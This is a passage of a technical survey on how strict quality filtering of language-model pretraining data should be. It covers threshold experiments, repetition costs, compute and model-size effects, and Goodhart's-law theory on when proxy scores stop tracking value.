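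Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference collection, KnowledgePile, into ten equal groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the model's loss on the highest-scoring group and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring documents also tended to be closest to ARC-Easy in the embedding space, which explains why accuracy improved while average loss got worse.

A developer who wanted to model the reference text well would have over-optimised, while one who wanted good results on ARC-Easy would have seen mostly gains. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch in an earlier experiment, where selecting data by writing style gave the lowest perplexity but little improvement on downstream tasks.

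The choice of benchmark may also explain much of the disagreement with Gao. Training on a narrow selection of explanatory text probably does little harm to scores on school science questions, but Gao's tasks also covered novels, biomedical research and everyday reasoning. The results of He and colleagues fit this explanation, since their top-scored text raised scores on ARC-Easy but lowered them on HellaSwag and Social IQa.

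### Threshold sweeps from 2026

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested strict filters on languages other than English. They trained a classifier on examples from many languages, then used it to select text for models with one billion parameters, each trained on 103 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

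| Share of text kept | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.54 | 36.35 |
| 15% | 42.09 | 38.97 |
| 10% | 40.64 | 38.55 |

Accuracy rises and then falls in both languages, though three data points locate the peak only roughly. Retraining a classifier on a different random sample could shift French accuracy by 0.8 points. The French decline of 1.45 points is larger than that, but the Spanish decline of 0.42 points is not convincing.

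A better classifier recovered some of the loss. Such classifiers usually learn to separate good examples from random web text. Turki and colleagues replaced the random text with documents that an earlier classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which were typically fluent but not very informative. When they again kept 10%, accuracy rose to 41.47% in French and 38.87% in Spanish. This suggests that the decline depends partly on how well the classifier ranks documents near the top, although the French gain is about as large as the variation from retraining.

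A strict selection of the Arabic text was too small to fill the training budget, so the researchers repeated it. Accuracy was 37.58% when they kept 56% of the text, 37.10% when they kept 20% and repeated it five times, and 37.00% when they kept 10% and repeated it ten times. Strictness and repetition increased together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) varied two thresholds at once. Their filter keeps a document if either of two classifiers scores it above that classifier's threshold, and the best combination they tried kept about 27% of the tokens. Loosening one threshold to the value used in an earlier filter, which relied on that classifier alone, kept more text but gave a worse model. However, they had trained the other classifier to find text resembling the benchmarks' training questions, so the best combination may not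 suit other tasks.

Each of these peaks applies to a particular training budget. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough compute, training on the unfiltered pool beats training on every filtered version it tested.

### Misranking, similarity and repetition

A filter curve can fall for three reasons:

- **Misranking.** The highest-scoring documents are individually less useful than some with lower scores.
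- **Similarity.** Each of the highest-scoring documents is useful, but they resemble one another so closely that many of them add little.
- **Repetition.** A strict filter leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same documents many times.

More than one can be at work in the same experiment. Separating them requires different comparisons.

| Experiment | What it holds fixed | What it can establish |
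|---|---|---|
| Fill training sets of equal size from a much larger pool | Amount of text and repetition | Whether performance falls without extra repetition |
| Train on a small random sample, repeated as often as the strict selection | Average quality and diversity | How much harm repetition does |
| Estimate each document's effect on the model separately | The rest of the training set | Whether the score misranks documents |
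| Compare subsets with the same scores but different diversity | The scores | How much harm similarity does |

#### Repetition

Gao, He and colleagues, and Nait Saada and colleagues all used pools large enough to give every model the same amount of text, so repetition cannot explain the declines they found. It may explain the Arabic results of Turki and colleagues, and part of the decline that Longpre and colleagues found, because stricter filtering left less text in both cases.

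To isolate the effect of repetition in Arabic, researchers could train one model on a random 10% of the text, repeated ten times, and another on the unfiltered text, repeated much less. Because the random sample would have about the same average quality and mix of topics as the unfiltered text, any drop in performance would come from having fewer distinct documents.

#### Misranking

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on text from separate ranges of scores instead of everything above a threshold. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the text in the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%. This result counts against the idea that a higher score means better training text. But the researchers note that the middling ranges may have been more diverse, which could also explain the result.

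The researchers also found that the classifier had learned to give short documents high scores, because documents in OpenOrca, one of the reference collections, were shorter than those in the pool. This bias disappeared when they trained the classifier on pool documents similar in length to OpenOrca's.

Writing style can also skew a classifier's scores. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. Three widely used classifiers of educational value gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. With a common threshold, roughly one document in 20 passed the filter only after rewriting.

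Some of that increase may reflect a real improvement, since other researchers have used similar rewriting to improve training data. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train language models on the two versions, so they could not tell whether the rewritten documents were better training text.

*An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests misranking more directly. It compares GPT-4o's ratings of the educational value of code samples with an estimate of how much each sample helps a model on particular programming tasks. The estimated benefit tended to fall as the rating rose from 1 to 4, but on a Java task it rose very slightly.

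Because this method estimates each sample's effect separately, similarity among the highest-rated samples should matter much less. The finding is good evidence that a plausible quality score can misrank training examples. But it concerns code and a language model's ratings, so it doesn't show that misranking caused the declines on web text.

#### Similarity

The evidence on similarity is more indirect. Fan and colleagues removed every document below a quality threshold, then compared two ways of selecting from the rest. Selecting by quality scores alone gave a worse model than selecting by quality and diversity together. The threshold kept the lowest-scoring documents out of both selections, but it didn't make the two selections' scores equal. Selecting for diversity also meant accepting some documents with lower quality scores, and those documents could be better than their scores indicate.

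*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* suggests that the quality filter did worse than diverse selection on code because it had removed too much text about code. When the same curated code made up 30% of each training set, loss on code was still higher with filtered web text (0.637 bits per byte) than with diverse web text (0.625).

But random web text did worse than either, with a loss of 0.645. The ranking was the same when the training sets contained only web text. At that strictness, where the filter kept 40% of the pool, losing text about code made filtering less helpful on code but not harmful.

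None of these experiments compares subsets with matching scores. Researchers could do so by drawing one training set from a few clusters of similar documents, then matching each document with another of the same score to build a second set spread over many clusters. Doing this once with the top 5% of documents and again with documents of middling score would separate the two remaining explanations. If similarity causes the decline, choosing the top-scoring documents from more clusters should restore performance. If misranking causes it, the middling documents should still train a better model than the top-scoring ones when both sets are equally diverse.

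## How the best amount of selection changes with compute and model size

The peak in accuracy that Gao found may move as compute and model size change. A developer with more compute may do better with a looser filter, because a long training run has to repeat the little text that a strict filter leaves, and because low-quality text seems to harm larger models less.

### What repetition costs a strict filter

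In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) criticised the practice of choosing filter thresholds without considering how long the model would train. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and filtered web images by how well each one fitted its caption. When training covered 32 million samples, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best. That advantage shrank as training lengthened, because the filtered data was repeated more often. At 640 million samples, training on a filtered set one tenth the size of the pool produced a worse model than training on the whole pool.

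For illustration, suppose a pool holds 100 billion tokens, a token from the top 10% is worth twice as much as an average token from the top 50%, and each repeat pass over the same text is worth 80% of the previous one. The table gives the total value of training, measured in billions of average top-50% tokens seen for the first time.

| Training budget (tokens) | Passes over top 10% | Value | Passes over top 50% | Value |
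|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 50 billion | 5 | 67 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 89 | 2 | 90 |
| 200 billion | 20 | 99 | 4 | 148 |

Every row uses the same classifier and documents. The strict filter is twice as good at the smallest budget, about equal at 100 billion tokens and well behind at 200 billion. The top 10% can never be worth more than 100, however long training continues.

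*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the real discount by comparing models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The invented example reaches that point at about seven passes, so its discount is realistic.

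The example favours strict filters too much in one respect, because it assumes that another pass over the same text always helps. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended with a higher loss than one trained on the same text only once.

They also found a simple formula for the extra loss from using repeated text in place of fresh text. For R passes over U distinct tokens by a model with N parameters,

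extra loss ≈ 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N / U.

A stricter filter raises z in two ways, by increasing the number of passes and by reducing the number of distinct tokens. If a model with 300 million parameters has a budget of 6 billion tokens and a pool of 3 billion, keeping half the pool means four passes and an extra loss of about 0.012. The extra loss grows to about 0.10 if the filter keeps only a fifth of the pool, because the model then makes ten passes over fewer distinct tokens.

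The formula also includes model size. When Chai and Xiong held the amount of distinct text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that when high-quality text was mixed into unrepeated web data, the best number of repeats depended mostly on the subject, and for mathematics it rose with model size.

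Changing the training settings can reduce the damage from repeating data. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. The models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered collection. One pass over the text gave an average score of 0.550 on 22 tasks, while ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.489. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523.

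With that adjustment, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text gave better results than one pass over ten times as much text from RefinedWeb, the less strictly filtered collection that contains it. This is good evidence that strict filtering can still work better in a moderately long training run. But Fang and colleagues expect it to work worse than looser filtering when data are much scarcer than compute.

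### An unfiltered pool against five filters

Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested that condition in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They asked which dataset produces the lowest loss when there is no limit on model size or training time. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
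|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three of these filters and several similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

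The researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for different lengths of time. They tuned weight decay, as Fang and colleagues recommended, and measured average loss on three other text collections.

The unfiltered pool produced the worst models at low compute and the best at high compute. The smallest model showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on the pool than on the four looser filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the pool. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the pool than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached this point earlier. The largest model had the lowest loss, 3.37, when trained on the unfiltered pool.

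DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of the sample is only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Large models still did better when trained on the pool, provided they trained for long enough.

The results show that the same unselected data can rank last or first depending on the model and the training budget. Because the five filters measure different things, the results do not show the point at which stricter selection on a single score stops improving performance.

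### Adding junk on purpose

Scarcity explains why strict filters do badly in long runs, but not why large models tolerate so much bad text. To test this tolerance, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the pool. One was random strings of letters arranged like words. The other was extra Common Crawl documents with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the pool.

Random strings and shuffled documents both harmed the smallest model. With larger models, the random strings did less harm and the shuffled documents became useful. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled documents than without them in every version except the one with the most junk. The researchers expected that version to catch up too, but did not train it long enough to find out.

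A model can still learn from shuffled documents that "France" and "Paris" are related, because the words often appear in the same documents. The benefit disappeared when the researchers measured loss only on the first token of each test document, probably because the model then has no earlier words to help it tell whether the text is shuffled.

They suggest that a large enough network can use different parts to handle junk and good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks with completely separate inputs. If the model's rank, a measure of its capacity, is at least the number of tasks, it can fit all of them as well as possible. With a lower rank, it may have to lose accuracy on some tasks to fit others. The idea that language models separate junk in this way is still a conjecture, though it fits the results.

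### From a small sample to all of Common Crawl

The amount of training needed before unfiltered text outperforms its filtered version grows faster than the size of the pool. The researchers compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb at several pool sizes. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text outperformed RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text could outperform RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

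From these crossing points, Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute would make it better to leave a Common Crawl archive of 240 trillion tokens unfiltered. They measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. They got about 10³⁰ FLOPs both when they assumed 600 tokens per parameter and when they assumed four passes over the data. They put the largest recent pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

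That estimate is a long extrapolation, because the full archive is 24,000 times as large as the biggest pool the researchers tested. It also applies only to RefinedWeb, not to stricter or better filters. The two methods agree, but this gives the estimate only limited support because both rely on the same crossing points. For training runs well below 10³⁰ FLOPs, the researchers expect filtering to remain important.

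Their main measure was loss. Accuracy on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern but varied much more. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering can improve accuracy while making loss worse, so the crossing points for harder tasks could be quite different.

The experiments also did not train models on pools with added plausible false statements, the kind of bad data most likely to hurt a large model. A fluent page that gives the wrong capital of France is harder to tell apart from ordinary prose than a random string is. The researchers looked for such pages by matching Common Crawl documents to questions on four academic subjects and having a language model classify them. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1.

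A calculation in the same paper shows why this ratio matters. It assumes that a model's confidence in an answer equals the share of relevant training text that supports it. Filtering then helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong text than of the right text. A perfect filter lowers the loss on the answer by 0.69 if half the relevant text is wrong, but by only 0.05 if 5% is wrong. A very strict filter may do harm by removing most of the correct text on an obscure subject.

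### Looser filters without repetition

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* that the best threshold can change even when no text repeats. They ranked documents by similarity to the training questions of ten benchmarks, then trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC. They fitted curves to the results and compared the thresholds at the best model size for each compute budget.

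The top 3% gave the highest accuracy below about 10²¹ FLOPs, the top 10% around 10²² and the top 30% above 10²³. A fitted formula summarises the trend:

best percentage to keep ≈ 0.00004 × C^0.25, where C is training compute in FLOPs.

Ten times as much compute raises the best share by a factor of about 1.8. On a second pool, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, so the same increase in compute raises the best share by a factor of about 1.4. When the researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only lengthened training, the shift was similarly slow, and the best threshold stayed below 30% across the range they considered. This suggests much of the faster shift on Nemotron-CC came from the larger models that go with larger budgets.

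The curves were fitted to models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the switch to 30% is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect that the extrapolation explains the disagreement.

The two results may be compatible. The largest training run that Nait Saada and colleagues list used about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Between their 350-million-parameter run and that one, the formula predicts an increase only from about 3% to 7%, which noise could easily hide. If so, nobody has yet measured the larger shift directly.

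The choice of benchmarks matters here as well, because the same ten were used both to select the text and to test the models. On 39 other benchmarks, a large model trained on text selected this way from the second pool scored 44.2, the same as a model trained without filtering. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law. The best threshold for those other benchmarks could be looser at every budget.

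### Diversity and model size

Model size may also determine whether more diverse data help. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories. They started with 2,204 real examples and added increasing amounts of data written by GPT-4o. They scored diversity by dividing the number of different five-word sequences by the total number.

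They report that performance rose with diversity for the smallest model and fell with diversity for the largest. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Diversity fell as the dataset grew because the added examples resembled the existing ones, and training on many similar examples is much like making extra passes over a few. The largest model overfitted, while the smallest learned more slowly and benefited from the repetition.

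But this explanation implies the opposite correlations. If similar examples harmed the largest model, its performance would correlate positively with diversity. The reported signs would make sense for test loss, which the researchers used as their measure, because lower loss is better. In another of their experiments, the smallest model answered questions worse as diversity increased, which supports this reading.

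The study therefore gives evidence that the relationship between diversity and performance depends on model size, but weaker evidence of whether that relationship is positive or negative at each size. Even the dependence on model size is uncertain, because adding examples changed the dataset's size and its share of generated text as well as its diversity, and the smallest model came from an older family than the other two. If the corrected reading is right, larger models gain more from diversity, and the diversity score at which performance peaks could rise as models grow.

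### Thresholds in released datasets

Developers who publish training data have chosen very different amounts of filtering. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compares the sizes of several such datasets and estimates how much text remains after removing near-duplicates. FineWeb-Edu uses a classifier that rates educational value from 0 to 5.

| Dataset | Selection rule | Total tokens (trillions) | Distinct real tokens (trillions) |
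|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Score of 3 or more | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, looser version | Score of 2 or more | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Top 10% of RefinedWeb text by classifier score | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | All quality levels, plus rewritten text | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | Top level, plus generated questions and answers | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The percentages depend on the starting point. DCLM-Baseline keeps 10% of RefinedWeb text but only 1% to 2% of raw Common Crawl.

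Su and colleagues kept more text because they were planning for training runs of 15 trillion tokens, the length Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models. They thought the filtering for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which removed about 90% of the data, favoured benchmark gains over quantity. A long run on the remaining text would repeat the same documents many times. To recover more good text, they combined three classifiers and used each document's highest score, so a document needed a high score from only one of them. They also had a language model rewrite poor documents to remove errors and turn good ones into new forms, such as questions and answers.

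Experiments by Su and colleagues show why no single threshold suits every run. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 60.1% accuracy with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, 57.8% with the full dataset and 57.0% with DCLM. That budget required less than one pass over the high-quality part. A longer run took 7.2 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC. Using only the high-quality part would have meant between six and seven passes over it, and Su and colleagues instead used a weighted version of the whole dataset. The resulting model averaged 64.7%, against 64.2% for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

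This comparison shows that the broader dataset can support a long run, but not that the strict selection would have done worse, because Meta trained the other model on different data. The choice of threshold for the long run is still based mainly on measurements of repetition in other experiments.

Comparing the two versions of FineWeb-Edu comes closer to testing the threshold itself. In the 1-trillion-token runs, both averaged 53.2%. The stricter version was better on school science and commonsense questions, and the looser one was better on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. But the runs also differed in repetition, because the stricter version contains so little distinct text that the model saw each passage nearly four times on average.

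Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same practical limit. By default it keeps the top 10% of Nemotron-CC, which is 630 billion tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion or more used to train production models.

### Whether small trial runs choose the right data

Developers would like to find the best threshold with small models, but it depends on scale. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small training runs predict the results of larger ones. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets that differed in their sources, deduplication and filtering. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one.

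Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two datasets in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Extrapolating from curves fitted to several small model sizes did no better for the same compute. Very small models were enough to predict results on ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag needed much larger ones and BoolQ was almost unpredictable. On several benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions by measuring the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of how often it chose that answer.

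An 80% success rate means about 60 wrong choices among the 300 pairs. Errors are most likely between similar datasets, and neighbouring thresholds of one filter may produce very similar datasets. Repeated runs of the same large model could also differ by as much as 2 percentage points on most tasks, so some of the closest pairs may have no clear winner.

How well small runs predict large models' rankings of datasets also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, the Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates. At much lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three model families tested. Rankings can also persist as training lengthens. In experiments by Bilmes and colleagues, facility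 location's ranking of ImageNet subsets stayed largely the same.

These successes are consistent with the crossing points that Mohri and colleagues found, because the experiments vary different things. Magnusson and colleagues gave every model 100 tokens per parameter and trained on at most 100 billion tokens, while one of their sources contains 2.3 trillion. Text was rarely scarce, so their trials mostly compared the value of each dataset's tokens, not how soon a dataset would run out. In the unfiltered-pool experiment, each of the four looser filters beat no filter for the 15-million-parameter model, but no filter was better for the largest model, so a trial at the smaller size would have led to the wrong choice.

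A small trial can reproduce the data scarcity of a full training run if it shrinks the dataset along with the model. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 10 billion parameters for five passes over 2 trillion distinct tokens. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, a model with 100 million parameters would have the same extra loss from five passes over 20 billion tokens, using one ten-thousandth of the compute. If the trial instead drew 100 billion tokens from the full 2 trillion, it would repeat no tokens and make the strict filter look better than it is. Even the matched trial could favour too strict a filter, because low-quality data would harm the small model more than the large one.

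## Theory: when a proxy stops tracking its target

Experiments can locate a peak but rarely isolate its cause. Theorists instead assume a particular kind of error in the proxy and use a mathematical model to derive how performance changes as the score rises. Some kinds of error produce a peak, while others make the proxy less informative without making a higher score harmful.

### Normal errors

Most of these models write

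M = G + ξ,

where M is a document's proxy score, G is its value for training (the target) and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b. The expected target for a document that scores m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × a / (a + b).

The fraction a / (a + b) is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in value. When the two variances are equal, it is one half, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart. Whatever the variances, a high score overstates a document's value, but the higher-scoring of two documents is still probably the more valuable one.

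Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the target. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected target above a high threshold m is roughly

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The assumption that the target varies more than the error (a > b) guarantees a positive slope. Without it the slope can be negative, as with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, which give −0.25. Even then the relationship is a straight line, so jointly normal errors cannot make a proxy work at first and fail later. A negative slope holds over the whole range, so even a correlation study on ordinary datasets should reveal it.

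### Rare large errors

A small change to the error distribution is enough to create a peak. For example, the target can stay normal with variance 1 while the error has variance 1 for 99% of documents and variance 100 for the other 1%. That 1% could be pages that a classifier scores very inaccurately.

| Proxy score | Chance that the error is of the large kind | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
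| 4 | 7% | 1.87 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.53 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 |

If a high-scoring document's error is ordinary, its expected target is half the score. If the error is large, the expected target is only 1/101 of the score. With ordinary errors, a score of 6 is about 150 times less likely than a score of 4, because 6 is more than four standard deviations above the mean. With large errors, it is only about 10% less likely. Documents with large errors are therefore a minority of those scoring 4 but a majority of those scoring 6.

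The expected target peaks at about 1.90, near a score of 4.3. Above a score of 8 it slowly rises again, because nearly every document scoring that high has a large error, which makes the expected target the score divided by 101. It would not return to 1.90 until the score reached about 190, higher than any score in a real pool.

A filter keeps every example that scores above its threshold, so its curve shows the average target value across all those examples. The best threshold is about 3, which keeps 2% of the pool and gives an average target of 1.45. Raising the threshold to 4 keeps 0.6% and lowers the average to 0.95, and at 6 the average is 0.13. Over the whole pool, the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.58.

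By a standard result in probability theory, the expected target never falls as the score rises if the error is independent of the target and has a log-concave density, whatever the target's distribution. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. With such a density, a further unit of error is no more likely when the error is already large than when it is small. Normal and exponential errors have log-concave densities, but the mixture above does not, because its density drops steeply and then flattens out.

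If errors are independent of documents' value, a filter also cannot select documents with a lower average value than random selection would. A document of value G passes the threshold m if its error is at least m − G, so a more valuable document is at least as likely to pass as a less valuable one. He et al. found that a model trained on top-scored text performed worse than one trained on random text. Unless that result was noise, either the errors were related to the documents' value or the documents affected one another's value.

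### Thin and thick tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very fast in a normal distribution and slowly in a power law, whose density is proportional to x^−β for some exponent β. The smaller β is, the more slowly they become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several pairs of target and error distributions as a filter keeps an ever smaller share of a pool, assuming the error is independent of the target.

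| Target | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The expected target keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The expected target rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The expected target rises, then falls back to the pool's average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the target's | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
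| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the target's | The proxy and target become negatively correlated among the selected items |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Log-normal | The expected target rises, falls and rises again |

They proved every result except the last, which comes from numerical calculations that they treat with caution.

The power-law case reverses because large power-law errors tend to overshoot. Among items with target value g that pass a high threshold m, the average score is

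m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

With β = 4 and a threshold of m = 10, the items worth 0 that pass have an average score of 15, and the items worth 1 that pass average 14.5. The items worth 0 needed a larger error to pass, and the larger the error needed, the further the actual error exceeds it on average. Raising the threshold therefore removes a larger share of the items worth 1.

Two papers define weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak when the correlation between proxy and target among the selected items falls to zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect benign if the expected target still approaches its maximum although the correlation fades, weak if it stays below its maximum, and strong if it approaches its minimum. By these later definitions, the effect is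 benign when the target and the error are both normally distributed. A uniform target with power-law error gives a strong effect in the earlier paper but only a weak one in the later paper, because the expected target returns to the pool's average instead of falling to its minimum of zero.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves similar results for training a language model on an imperfect reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If the error has a thick tail, the model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true usefulness stays close to its starting level. If the error has a thin tail and is independent of usefulness, usefulness can grow without limit. Selecting high-reward outputs instead of training the model produces the same contrast.

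These theorems describe a limit that a developer may never approach. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples with two power laws, the decline begins only when selection keeps about one item in four million, while the web-text filters described earlier keep between about 1% and 90%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough guide to how strict a filter can be. For power-law errors that are small compared with the spread of the target, trouble can begin when the share kept falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation over the whole pool. A correlation of 0.9 would then justify discarding only about half the pool, and keeping the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The correlation alone is not enough to decide how strict a filter should be, because the limit also depends heavily on the tail of the errors. With normal errors there is no such limit at any correlation. In the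 mixed-error example, where the errors are not small, the formula would rule out any selection, although keeping 2% of the pool works best.

A developer also cannot judge the tail from the scores alone. A filter depends only on the order of the documents, so squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms changes the shape of the distribution without changing the selection. The important quantity is how many documents rank near the top because of errors in their scores.

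### Errors related to the target

Selecting by a proxy can do worse than chance when the proxy's errors depend on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the target, but a thicker tail for worse items. The highest scores then come mainly from very bad items, and the expected target value of the selected items falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

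Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case with an exact rate. The target follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors occur mostly when the target is small. Above a high threshold m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b is the exponent of the error's power law. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected target to a quarter. With b = 5, which is a thinner tail, doubling it cuts the expected target to a sixteenth. So a thinner tail makes the decline faster here, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. The result concerns very high thresholds and does not establish that the target rises first.

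El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between estimated and true user satisfaction was 0.8. The candidate with the highest estimated satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any candidate was 56,539.

Related errors are plausible in data selection. For example, a classifier might give a high score to advertising written to look like an encyclopaedia entry. The theorems don't establish whether such pages are common enough at the top of a real classifier's ranking to cause a decline in performance, so this has to be tested empirically.

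### When documents interact

All these results assume that each document has its own value and that a selection is as good as the average value of its documents. This is a fair approximation for a filter that removes scattered junk without changing the mix of topics. The approximation is poor when a strict filter changes the mix, and it makes little sense for a diversity score.

One way around this is to treat each possible subset as a single item, so that G is the performance of a model trained on the whole subset and M is the subset's score. The formulas then hold however the examples interact, but they describe an average over all subsets with a given score, under some rule for drawing subsets at random. A greedy algorithm returns one subset, which may perform very differently from that average. No one knows how a diversity score's errors are distributed over subsets, especially near the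 maximum. The tail theorems show that a peak is possible there, but not whether one will occur.

### An attribute missing from the proxy

Interactions between goals can produce a peak even if the proxy measures everything it covers without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits something of value when everything of value competes for the same resources. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

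Their arithmetic also applies to a training budget. Suppose a pool of 100 units of text consists of encyclopaedia articles, news, fiction and dialogue, and x units of any one kind add √x to performance, so each kind has diminishing returns. The proxy counts only the gains from encyclopaedia articles and news, and the pool starts with very little of either.

| Units each of encyclopaedia and news | Units each of fiction and dialogue | Proxy | Target |
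|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 9 | 41 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 36 | 14 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy score at first shifts the budget from plentiful kinds of text to scarce ones, which helps the model. Past an equal split, it shifts the budget from the kinds that are now scarce to those that are now plentiful, and at the maximum score the model is worse than it was at the start. If the pool had been balanced from the beginning, raising the score would never have helped.

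Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a decline is inevitable under two conditions. First, a large enough change in any direction must either exceed the available resources or lead to an undesirable outcome. This holds if every attribute gives diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses, the attributes' benefits and resource use simply add up, and the resources needed for an extra unit never shrink towards zero. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Fully optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute then ends badly, whatever algorithm is used.

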